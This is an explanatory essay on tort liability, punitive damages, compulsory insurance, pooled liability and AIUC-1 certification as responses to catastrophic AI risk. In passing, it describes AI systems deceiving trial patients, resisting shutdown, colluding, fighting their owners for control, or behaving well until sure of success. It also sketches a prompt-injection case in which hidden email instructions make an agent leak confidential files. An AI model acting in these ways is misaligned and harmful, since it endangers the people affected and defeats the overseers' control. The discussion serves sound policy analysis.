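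N covers only harms too large to pay for, so a court needs a threshold for such harms. Weil's paper sets it at $1 trillion, far above the $10 billion maximum of existing policies. On AXRP, Weil suggested starting with a low threshold and raising it for developers that prove they can insure more. A developer that bought $100 billion of cover would face ordinary compensatory damages for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards N.

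For the model in the opening example, N is $80 billion. Suppose it runs the clinical trial and injures 100 patients, who each lose $2 million. Their injuries are all of the same kind and no other kind is likely, so EP and EA are equal and cancel out.

### Harm done or harm expected

Weil's post is ambiguous about CT. It defines CT as total *expected* harm, but later treats estimating it as working out how much harm the system has actually done. Expected and actual harm differ whenever the accident was not certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening at the time of release, they differ by a factor of ten.

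| | CT as harm done | CT as expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $200 million | $20 million |
| Award to each patient | $800 million | $8 billion |
| Total if the accident happens | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| Expected payout at release | $8 billion | $80 billion |

Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Only the right-hand column achieves this. The developer pays nothing in the nine cases out of ten without an accident, so it must pay ten times N in the tenth. Shavell uses the same reasoning to double damages when half of injurers escape liability.

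However, Weil's own example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* follows the left-hand column. In it, 100 trial participants lose $100,000 each, and releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. N is therefore $2 billion, and each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. These awards add up to N, which is the right total only if the accident was certain to happen.

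The choice also affects what developers would do to avoid paying. Suppose a patch halves the chance of the trial accident, from 10% to 5%, and leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. If CT means expected harm, it falls to $10 million, each award doubles and the expected payout stays at $80 billion. If CT means harm done, the expected payout drops from $8 billion to $4 billion, even though extinction is no less likely. Weil's post states that reducing the smaller harms alone would not lower the expected punitive bill unless the developer eliminated them, which is true only if CT means expected harm.

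A serious drawback of that reading is that hardly any company could pay $800 billion. The total award is N divided by the probability of the accident, so it is largest when accidents are rare. If a defendant and its insurers can pay $10 billion and the probability of the accident is 10%, the scheme can charge in full only for values of N up to $1 billion, which corresponds to an extinction risk of one in 80 million. Weil accepts that the award would be too big to collect if the chance of catastrophe were high enough, but with a $10 billion limit even a tiny chance is too high. The compulsory insurance that Weil recommends alongside punitive damages could raise the limit.

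### Estimating the risk

Calculating N requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil proposes dividing the risk into specific paths to catastrophe and running two sets of evaluations on each. One set estimates the probability that the system is capable of following the path, and the other the probability that it would do so if capable. The product of these two probabilities and the size of the harm is the path's contribution to N.

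On one path, a model might help terrorists build a bioweapon. If testers put the chance that the model is capable of decisive help at 5%, the chance that a capable model would give that help at 1%, and the harm at $2 trillion, this path adds $1 billion to N. The sum over all paths is a lower bound, because the testers will not have thought of every path. Weil would also have them look for general warning signs, including deception, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, pursuit of long-term goals and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

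N must be the estimate that a reasonable person would have reached when the developer trained or released the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test advanced models, could use the accident to decide which paths to examine, but under Weil's rule they should not let it change their probabilities. Hindsight would distort the estimate upward, because the accident is evidence that the system was dangerous all along, and downward, because the developer will probably withdraw the system.

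Weil was less strict on AXRP, saying that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer knew or should have known, and that a jury could update on it to some extent. These positions are compatible if the accident leads investigators to evidence that already existed. For example, if the patients' lawyers discover that the system lied to its supervisors in tests before release, the jury could raise its estimate of N. If thorough tests had found nothing, the jury should not raise it much, even though the accident would be alarming.

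In almost every US state, relatives can sue over a death for what they lost, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule would reduce compensatory damages for a quick and painless human extinction to zero, because no relatives would survive to lose anything. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of the argument would apply the rule so literally, but suggests that legislatures change it. The $80 billion figure depends on legislatures doing so or courts disregarding the rule.

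### The elasticity problem

The elasticities are meant to direct the largest awards to the most revealing accidents. Suppose the trial system injures two groups of patients, one that it deceived into taking part and another that it gave the wrong dose because of an arithmetic error. Training the system not to deceive people might make a catastrophe much less likely, while correcting its arithmetic would make little difference. If the elasticities are 1 and 0.2, and each group accounts for half of the expected harm, the average is 0.6. Compared with what they would receive if the elasticities were equal, deceived patients then receive about 1.7 times as much, and patients given the wrong dose receive a third as much.

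An elasticity is difficult to measure because it depends on which precaution the developer takes. The developer could prevent deceptive recruitment by having a person approve every message to patients, which might eliminate nearly all the injuries but barely affect the risk of extinction. Or it could find out why the system learned to deceive and retrain it, which might reduce both. A court would have to predict which precaution a developer facing large damages would choose. An expert could test each precaution on a copy of the model and repeat the evaluations, but the result would be only as reliable as the estimates of N before and after the change.

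The formula uses only the ratio of EP to EA, so the elasticities determine how the plaintiffs share the money but not the total. The developer would still expect to pay N even if every accident had an elasticity of 0.01. This does not matter if juries can measure N well, because the developer can then pay less by making a catastrophe less likely. If they cannot, the developer's surest way to save money is to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits, which does almost nothing to prevent catastrophes when elasticities are low. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent smaller harms may not reduce uninsurable risk to the same degree, but sees no strong reason to expect this. One strong reason is that narrow fixes, such as the approval of messages to patients, are often cheaper than changing what a model has learned.

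### Hanson's simpler formula

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a way to avoid estimating N. His *Foom Liability* deals with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it and it kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such catastrophe, because so many things must go wrong for one to happen. Heavy liability for near misses, set higher the closer they came to catastrophe, should therefore lead developers to guard against the worst case too.

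Hanson would hold AI owners strictly liable and set total damages at

*D = (M + H) × Fᵏ*

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. (Hanson calls the exponent *N*, which has nothing to do with Weil's N.) The exponent *k* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
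- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

The clinical trial caused $200 million of harm. Suppose the law sets *M* at $50 million and *F* at 3. If the system acted as an agent, deceived people and had negligent owners, *k* is 3 and the developer owes $6.75 billion. If the developer persuades the jury that its monitoring was adequate, *k* is 2 and it owes $2.25 billion.

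Weil finds Hanson's formula arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, and many of the conditions are matters of degree, so juries would need almost as much discretion as before. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, suggested as a compromise that experts could spend a year designing a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea and said that a legislature could write such a rule into law, but did not think anyone yet knew how to design it. Hanson's proposal spares juries from deciding how likely extinction was, but the legislature would need some view of that danger to choose *M* and *F*.

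### Obstacles in American law

Under existing doctrine, the clinical trial would usually lead to no punitive damages. Courts generally require malice or recklessness, and a developer that honestly believed its system was safe probably showed neither. Weil argues that this requirement has little to do with deterrence, because ordinary damages can be too low to deter even when nobody acted maliciously. But Weil does not expect courts to drop it. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and courts ignored it. Many judges and scholars also think punitive damages express society's disapproval, which is hard to justify against a careful defendant.

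The US Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has interpreted its guarantee of due process to limit how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court wrote that few awards with a ratio above single digits would be acceptable. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. In the $80 billion example it is 400 to 1 if CT means harm done and 4,000 to 1 if it means expected harm.

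Some precedent supports Weil. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and almost all of N is a risk to such people. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that Weil's use of punitive damages is unprecedented, may violate due process and would require a change affecting all of tort law.

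Weil thinks a statute might solve much of the constitutional problem, because the Court is partly concerned that defendants should know in advance what they may have to pay. A statute would give them that notice, but it would do less to meet the objection in *Philip Morris*. It would also be hard to pass, since, as Weil acknowledges, legislatures that change tort law nearly always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes that politicians will one day be alarmed enough to consider banning the most powerful models, and that making developers pay for the risks they take will then look moderate.

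Awarding billions of dollars to each injured patient would also look strange, but the developer's incentive is the same whoever receives the money. Weil's paper considers diverting part of it to a fund for AI safety, and Hanson later added that most of the damages should go to a wider group than the victims.

### Juries and disagreement about risk

Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by orders of magnitude. If the patients' expert puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 and the developer's expert puts it at one in a million, N is either $8 trillion or $80 billion. Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely and leave out much of the available information.

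Weil replies that juries already settle disputes between experts and put figures on things as vague as pain and suffering. Their errors do little damage if overestimates are as likely as underestimates, because a developer bases its decisions on what it expects to pay, and random errors should cancel out. In response to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil also argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. A regulator must make one before anything has gone wrong, and must also know which precautions to demand.

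The second reply is stronger than the first. Random errors do not cancel out when the defendant can pay only a limited amount, because bankruptcy reduces what it pays on overestimates but not on underestimates. Suppose the correct award is $800 billion, and half of juries would award $100 billion and the other half $1.5 trillion. The average award is correct, but if the developer and its insurers can pay at most $1 trillion, they expect to pay only $550 billion.

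Large, uncertain awards also give developers a reason to spend money on lawyers. In the $80 billion example, a legal team that reduced the jury's figure by 1% would save the developer an expected $800 million. Trout suspects that developers would see this as a safer use of money than safety research, partly because a punitive award shows only vaguely what they should fix. Trout would instead have developers pay the government fees in advance, based on expert surveys of the risk.

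### Catastrophes without warning

Weil's scheme also needs smaller accidents related to the catastrophe, which Trout notes may be hard to find. On AXRP, Filan suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil described two kinds of accident that might still occur. A system may pursue only a short-term goal, such as finishing the trial, and do nothing to avoid discovery afterwards. Or it may try to take control and fail, perhaps after defrauding people to gather resources.

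Weil thinks few such accidents are needed. If developers expect to pay for them, the threat of punitive damages could change their behavior even if no court ever awards any. However, a developer can escape the threat by preventing the accidents without reducing the underlying danger, a failure that Weil said on AXRP worried him. The limit on what developers can pay makes this easier. If the developer in the $80 billion example cut the chance of the trial accident from 10% to 1% without changing the risk of extinction, the correct total award would rise to $8 trillion. But if the developer could pay only $1 trillion, its expected payout would fall from $80 billion to $10 billion.

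Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the mechanism fails for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. A developer could be confident that it would never be sued over a smaller accident, and it could not pay for the catastrophe if it happened. Such risks may well include the most frightening ones, such as a system that behaves perfectly until it is sure of success.

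### Liability or regulation

In Lawfare in 2024, Weil debated with van der Merwe and colleagues how large a role tort law should play. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued that it should be secondary to safety rules that regulators set and enforce in advance, partly because of the judgment-proof problem. They added that judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider it unfair. Tort doctrine also develops slowly, since cases can take years and most end in settlements that set no precedent.

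Weil agreed that existing law cannot deter very large harms, and proposed punitive damages as the remedy. Because courts move slowly, Weil wanted legislatures to announce the new rules before the first accident. Weil also argued that regulation would be inadequate, because regulators are good at making companies adopt established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A developer that must pay for the risks it creates, by contrast, has a reason to look for new precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues feared that strict liability would hold back useful innovation. Weil replied that it would do so only where the risks outweighed the benefits, and that governments could subsidize any wider benefits directly.

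Ramakrishnan, one of Weil's opponents in that exchange, raised another objection in 2026. Society depends heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking for those dangers and disclosing what they find. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. The objection is especially strong against Weil's formula, because a developer's own tests for catastrophic behaviour would be the plaintiffs' best evidence for a high N. Ignorance would not be a complete defence, because Weil's standard covers risks the developer should have known about, but the plaintiffs would have the same trouble as PocketOS proving what a skipped test would have found.

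## Compulsory insurance and pooled liability for catastrophic harm

Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, a jury would estimate the risk of catastrophe only after an accident. Under several other proposals, a commercial insurer, a group of rival developers or the government would estimate it beforehand and stand to lose money if the estimate was too low. Most of these proposals borrow from the way the United States insures nuclear power plants.

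### The nuclear precedent

Utilities were at first unwilling to build nuclear plants because they could not buy affordable insurance against a major accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plant operators to carry insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes three layers of cover. Commercial insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Strictly, the Act promises only that Congress will consider further compensation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that the Act's cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident could do.

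Insurers pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has a monopoly on the bottom layer of coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how ANI sets a plant's premium. ANI's nuclear engineers inspect each site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. ANI also shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the operator, who can see what to fix. The ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's internal safety index.

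Three sets of inspectors could agree and still be wrong about how often reactors fail. Trout therefore also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The leading government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of accident data found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so the high figure might reflect insurers' caution rather than knowledge of reactors. With about 100 reactors in operation, it implies serious core damage about every four years. The United States has had none since Three Mile Island in 1979, so either the plants became much safer or the insurers were too pessimistic.

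ANI's engineers also have an easier job than an AI insurer's engineers would, because a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, while a frontier developer may replace its best model several times during a one-year policy.

### Strict, exclusive and limited liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the target (such as a power grid).

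Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for these events. Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the cloud provider or the business using the model. One policy could then cover the whole loss, and insurers would not have to commit money to several companies for the same event. The law would cap liability well above what developers could pay from their own assets. Trout thinks raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

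Developers would have to insure this liability because they could not pay the largest claims themselves. Insurance would also counter a form of the winner's curse, in which the companies that move fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. An optimistic founder can dismiss the cost of a possible future claim, but would have to pay the premium every year.

The insurer would want different evidence under strict liability than under negligence. Trout's 2025 article notes that courts applying negligence mostly compare a defendant with its industry. An insurer covering every frontier developer could therefore keep claims down by checking that each one meets the prevailing standard. It would mainly collect evidence of care and would have little reason to pay for research that might raise the standard. Under strict liability, it would also pay for accidents at careful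 companies, so it would need to estimate the risk and would gain from any research that reduced it.

The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld argues, in an abstract that Robinette reproduces on a law blog, that most supporters of strict liability overlook one of its costs. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If an AI system injures someone and the treatment costs $50,000, the victim's health insurer may pay for it and the developer's liability insurer may pay damages for the same expense. The public pays for both policies, through health premiums and higher prices for AI products. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off even if it made AI safer, because the extra insurance might cost them more than the added safety is worth.

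This objection is serious against strict liability for everyday injuries but weaker against Trout's proposal, which covers only rare events whose victims would often have too little insurance of their own. There is also less duplication where a health insurer can reclaim its payment from the victim's damages.

### Two ways to write the mandate

How well compulsory insurance works depends largely on who must buy it, what it must cover, and who provides it. Trout's 2025 article compares a mandate that would achieve little with one that might work.

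| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude harms such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
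| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no subsidiary that insures only its parent |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers under the broad mandate. They would sell small policies, do a modest amount of analysis and learn from claims whether their prices were right. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries known as pure captives. Because the parent bears a captive's losses, no outsider would have a reason to question the parent's view of its own safety.

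An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few developers would have to study how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it, rather than wait for claims. For a biological attack, it might ask how much the model helps a novice, how often its safeguards fail, and how easily a thief could copy the model. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) also supports compulsory insurance and suggests basing premiums on training compute, evaluations of capability and safety, and the scale of deployment. Insurers would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download the model. They would charge more where they were unsure, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to evaluate.

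Even under the narrow mandate, the insurer would care about only part of the risk. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, and the policy pays at most $2 billion. The insurer's expected cost is $2 million a year. If the disaster would instead cost $2 trillion, society's expected loss is a thousand times larger, but the insurer's is still $2 million. The insurer therefore has good reason to measure how likely a disaster is, but no reason to find out how far the losses might exceed the policy limit. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, and suggests making insurers disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

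It is also unclear who would sell such a policy. After talking to insurers, Trout expected a few specialists to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at 6–10% of the policy limit per year, and the market to fail somewhere beyond $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year, enough to fund a full payout every twelve or thirteen years. Insurers have no evidence that disasters will be that frequent, so much of the price reflects their uncertainty. The title of Allen (2026), *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, suggests that the industry has since become warier.

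AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think the bonds could help but would be expensive, because the whole sum must be held in a trust in case of a disaster. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also know far less about the danger than the developers do, so someone would still have to assess it before the bond is issued.

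Trout proposes that, if the market fails, the government threaten to make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool like ANI that covers what no single insurer will. The threat is meant to push developers to insure one another, which Trout prefers.

### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

A mutual insurer belongs to the firms it insures, which pay the premiums, bear the losses and get back any surplus. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a 2026 article by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes one for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The article contrasts this with litigation, where most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, and experts seldom investigate what went wrong. Dattani, Trout and Kvist work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting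 Company, so they have a professional interest in the growth of AI insurance.

The case for compulsory insurance and pooled liability rests largely on the nuclear industry. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. According to Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, in one case managers at a utility ignored warnings, the institute told the utility's board and the federal regulator, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

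A mutual could also obtain better evidence than an outside insurer. Trout suggests members could lend their engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do. An engineer who has run dangerous-capability tests at one company would know which results to ask for at another, and would recognize a test that was too easy. The mutual could require unpublished test results and near-miss reports as a condition of cover. But developers may be reluctant to show these to a rival's employees, so the mutual would need staff whom every member trusted with its secrets.

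Pooling works best with many members whose losses are unrelated, but frontier AI has few developers, and their risks are closely related. If five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, which they could afford, but a $200 billion loss would require $40 billion from each. They might also have to pay when they were least able to. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a market crash, which would reduce the value of all five companies at once. Trout and colleagues favour a mutual but would combine it with other sources of money, including the government.

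### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes a scheme in which a developer that causes a catastrophe pays first, and the other frontier developers must cover any damages it can't pay. US states similarly require insurance companies to help pay the claims of a failed competitor's customers.

If a developer caused $300 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, its rivals would owe the remaining $200 billion, in proportion to how risky each of them is. Friedman would estimate riskiness with a formula based on factors such as a company's training compute, the size of its models in parameters and its AI revenue. A rival assigned a 10% share would owe $20 billion for an accident it did not cause.

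No official would need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Friedman expects developers to watch one another, because each could end up paying for the others' mistakes. They might agree on safety practices, require outside audits, share techniques for controlling models or set up a mutual insurer. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption so that companies can cooperate without fear of prosecution. Developers would decide for themselves what evidence to demand from one another, but it would probably resemble what a mutual insurer would collect.

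Each company would still have too little reason to monitor its competitors on its own. If auditing a competitor costs $50 million and lowers the expected shared bill by $200 million, the audit is worthwhile for the industry. But a company responsible for 10% of the bill saves only $20 million, so it will not pay for the audit alone. The rivals need an agreement to split the cost, and a mutual would be a natural way to enforce it.

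The formula has a similar weakness because its inputs (compute, parameters and revenue) measure a company's size and don't change when the company spends more on safety. Smaller companies therefore owe less, whereas Friedman argues that safer companies will owe less and will take more care as a result. Adding evaluation results to the formula would reward safety directly, although companies would then have a reason to choose easy tests.

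Friedman also considers the risk that a company will become careless if its rivals will pay for its mistakes. The simplest safeguard is to charge the rivals only once the responsible company has nothing left. But Friedman worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its staff and technology. One alternative is to charge the rivals earlier but treat their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay.

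The industry's combined assets limit what any such scheme can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI system that helped someone release a worse virus could bankrupt every developer and still leave most victims without compensation.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments end up paying for disasters of this size whether or not they planned to. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that governments charge developers for that protection in advance. A developer would pay a fee for every training run above a threshold of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts would estimate how likely each one was in a regular survey.

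If a training run had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million. For the model in Weil's example, with its one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the fee would be $80 billion. That exceeds the developer's expected earnings of $50 billion, so it would not train the model. Unlike punitive damages, the fee would not depend on an earlier accident or lawsuit. It would not really be insurance, because no government could pay a claim after human extinction. Trout accepts that the scheme can also be seen as a tax on risk.

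The survey would include developers, who know most about their models but want low fees. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert chooses an answer and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, with an information score of

*log (actual share ÷ predicted share)*

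Suppose 30% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but the typical prediction was that 20% would. Everyone who gave that answer scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. If 40% put the chance below 0.1% and the typical prediction was 55%, those experts each score about –0.32. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than everyone else predicts. Giving their true opinion is therefore the best way to get a high score, provided most other people answer honestly too.

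A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from a high score. Trout therefore proposes either making the rewards very large or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Independent experts would make up most of the panel, and the government would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

The experts can still be wrong, because their score depends on other people's answers and not on whether a disaster happened. An honest panel with a shared misconception would set the wrong fee. The fee also depends on how the answers are averaged. If half the panel says one in 10,000 and half says one in a million, the arithmetic mean is about one in 20,000 and the geometric mean is one in 100,000, so using the arithmetic mean makes the fee about five times as high.

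Trout criticizes the nuclear programme for basing its government indemnity fees on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. The AI fee could repeat that mistake, because Trout's sample survey question asks experts how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Their answer would be the same for careful and reckless developers. To reward care, the survey would have to describe each developer's safeguards and test results, so the experts would need to see much the same evidence as an insurer.

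The revenue would help pay for safety research, with the largest subsidies going to projects that several developers support. Trout adopts quadratic financing, a formula that adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. A project given $1 million by each of four developers would receive $16 million in total, while a project given $4 million by one developer would receive no subsidy.

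Other designs have private insurers cover losses before the state does. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for the most extreme ones. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues also want private companies to bear the first losses. They call the federal terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and note that it may have encouraged carelessness. They suggest that the government could demand security measures or contributions from developers in return for a guarantee. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, information that no private evaluator could produce.

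### Whether anyone can price the risk

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one, because cyber insurers have struggled with a similar task. Trout replies in the 2025 article that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack particular safeguards, even if they cannot price each safeguard. Insurers can also base premiums on company size and sector, which would discourage a company from deploying a risky product too widely but would do little to make the product safer.

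Trout also reviews how insurers handled other catastrophes and finds that they do reasonably well with dangers they have thought about. Life insurers plan for pandemics and coped with Covid-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 11, 2001, commercial policies typically included terrorism at no extra charge. Cyber insurers stayed profitable through the NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost them about $3 billion.

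Trout acknowledges that the cyber insurers were profitable partly because of policy limits and exclusions, which the narrow mandate would partly remove. Profits are also weak evidence that an insurer has priced rare events correctly. An insurer that set its premiums for a disaster expected once in 100 years, when the true rate was once in 30 years, would still have a 71% chance of going a decade without one.

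Weil thinks an insurer can provide coverage without a precise estimate of the risk, as long as it can set a price it is willing to accept. Insurers covered satellite launches and commercial nuclear plants before they had a history of losses. So a market can exist without good estimates, but a developer can learn little about which precautions to take from a price that mostly reflects uncertainty.

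Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes an easier first step. The federal government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and it could require the same for severe AI disasters. This would need no new liability rule and could reveal policies that unintentionally cover AI catastrophes. But estimating the cost of a specified disaster does not show how likely it is.

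## What AI insurers ask applicants to show

Compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes is still a proposal. Policies available in late 2026 cover more ordinary losses, such as those caused when a customer service agent gives a caller the wrong information. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists coverage limits of $25 million at the specialist Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC arranges cover only after an applicant's product has faced thousands of simulated attacks. Many other insurers have no reason to ask about AI, because their policies exclude it or do not mention it.

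### Exclusions and silent cover

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that took effect on January 1, 2026. Insurers that use Verisk's forms can add these exclusions to general liability policies, which most businesses rely on when someone sues over an injury or damaged property. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader "absolute" exclusion for other policies, including those that cover company directors and professional errors. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial have also made filings.

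One reason insurers exclude AI risks is that they fear many claims at once. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers together. Some insurers of architects and engineers also justified their exclusions with Stanford research that found hallucination rates (how often a model makes things up) of 20–33% for legal AI tools and 58–88% for general-purpose models. Mistakes about case law are weak evidence of how AI performs on building plans, but this is an early case of insurers using technical evidence to refuse a risk rather than to price it.

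Silent cover persists because many cyber, crime and professional liability policies still don't mention AI. Suppose someone uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email that make an AI agent send out confidential files. A cyber policy may pay only for "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and the insurer could argue that the agent had permission to open every file it sent. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that disputes over such policies may already be forming.

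Both kinds of cover can also apply to different parts of one loss. In 2024 fraudsters imitated a chief financial officer on a video call and stole $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. The insurer Coalition now sells an add-on that expressly covers the cost of responding to a deepfake, but the wording of the victim's crime policy still determines whether it recovers the stolen money.

Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks a decade ago. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the Lloyd's of London market told its insurers to state in every property policy whether it covered cyber losses. Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators require similar disclosure for AI. Disclosure would increase demand for technical evidence only where insurers chose to cover AI, since an insurer that excludes AI has no use for a customer's test results. Some older kinds of insurance already create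 such demand. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims, for example, now want applicants to document how they control bias in AI systems.

### The AIUC-1 route

AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025, requires applicants to first earn a certificate under its own standard, AIUC-1, which has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has raised $40 million. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance should give AI companies the incentive to be careful, because regulation is hard to get right and the companies are already retreating from their voluntary commitments.

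An applicant begins by choosing which agent to certify. The standard applies to a particular agent in use, not to a company or to the underlying model. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the first auditing firm that AIUC authorized, sets out four further steps, which usually take four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC collects the applicant's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and looks for gaps.
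2. AIUC helps the applicant fill them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios based on real threats, to see whether it leaks data, invents facts, misuses its tools or obeys planted instructions.
4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Sensiba, another auditing firm, adds that the auditor must look at production code, configuration and logs. This is more demanding than a questionnaire, in which a company can describe a safeguard it never switched on.

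Some AIUC-1 controls require much less evidence than others. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to keep a repository of model cards, datasheets and interpretability reports for major systems, which an applicant could meet whatever the reports contained. The controls on society require applicants to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society.

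An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the holder must pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Under one of the testing controls, quoted by LatticeFlow AI, qualified third parties check for harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, bias and deception. Quarterly testing suits products that change often, but an agent's maker could still replace the underlying model the day after a test.

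### ElevenLabs's policy

ElevenLabs makes AI voices and a platform for building agents that answer the phone. On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced in a press release issued by AIUC that it was the first company to go live with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. ElevenLabs reported on its own website that its agents had undergone 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk.

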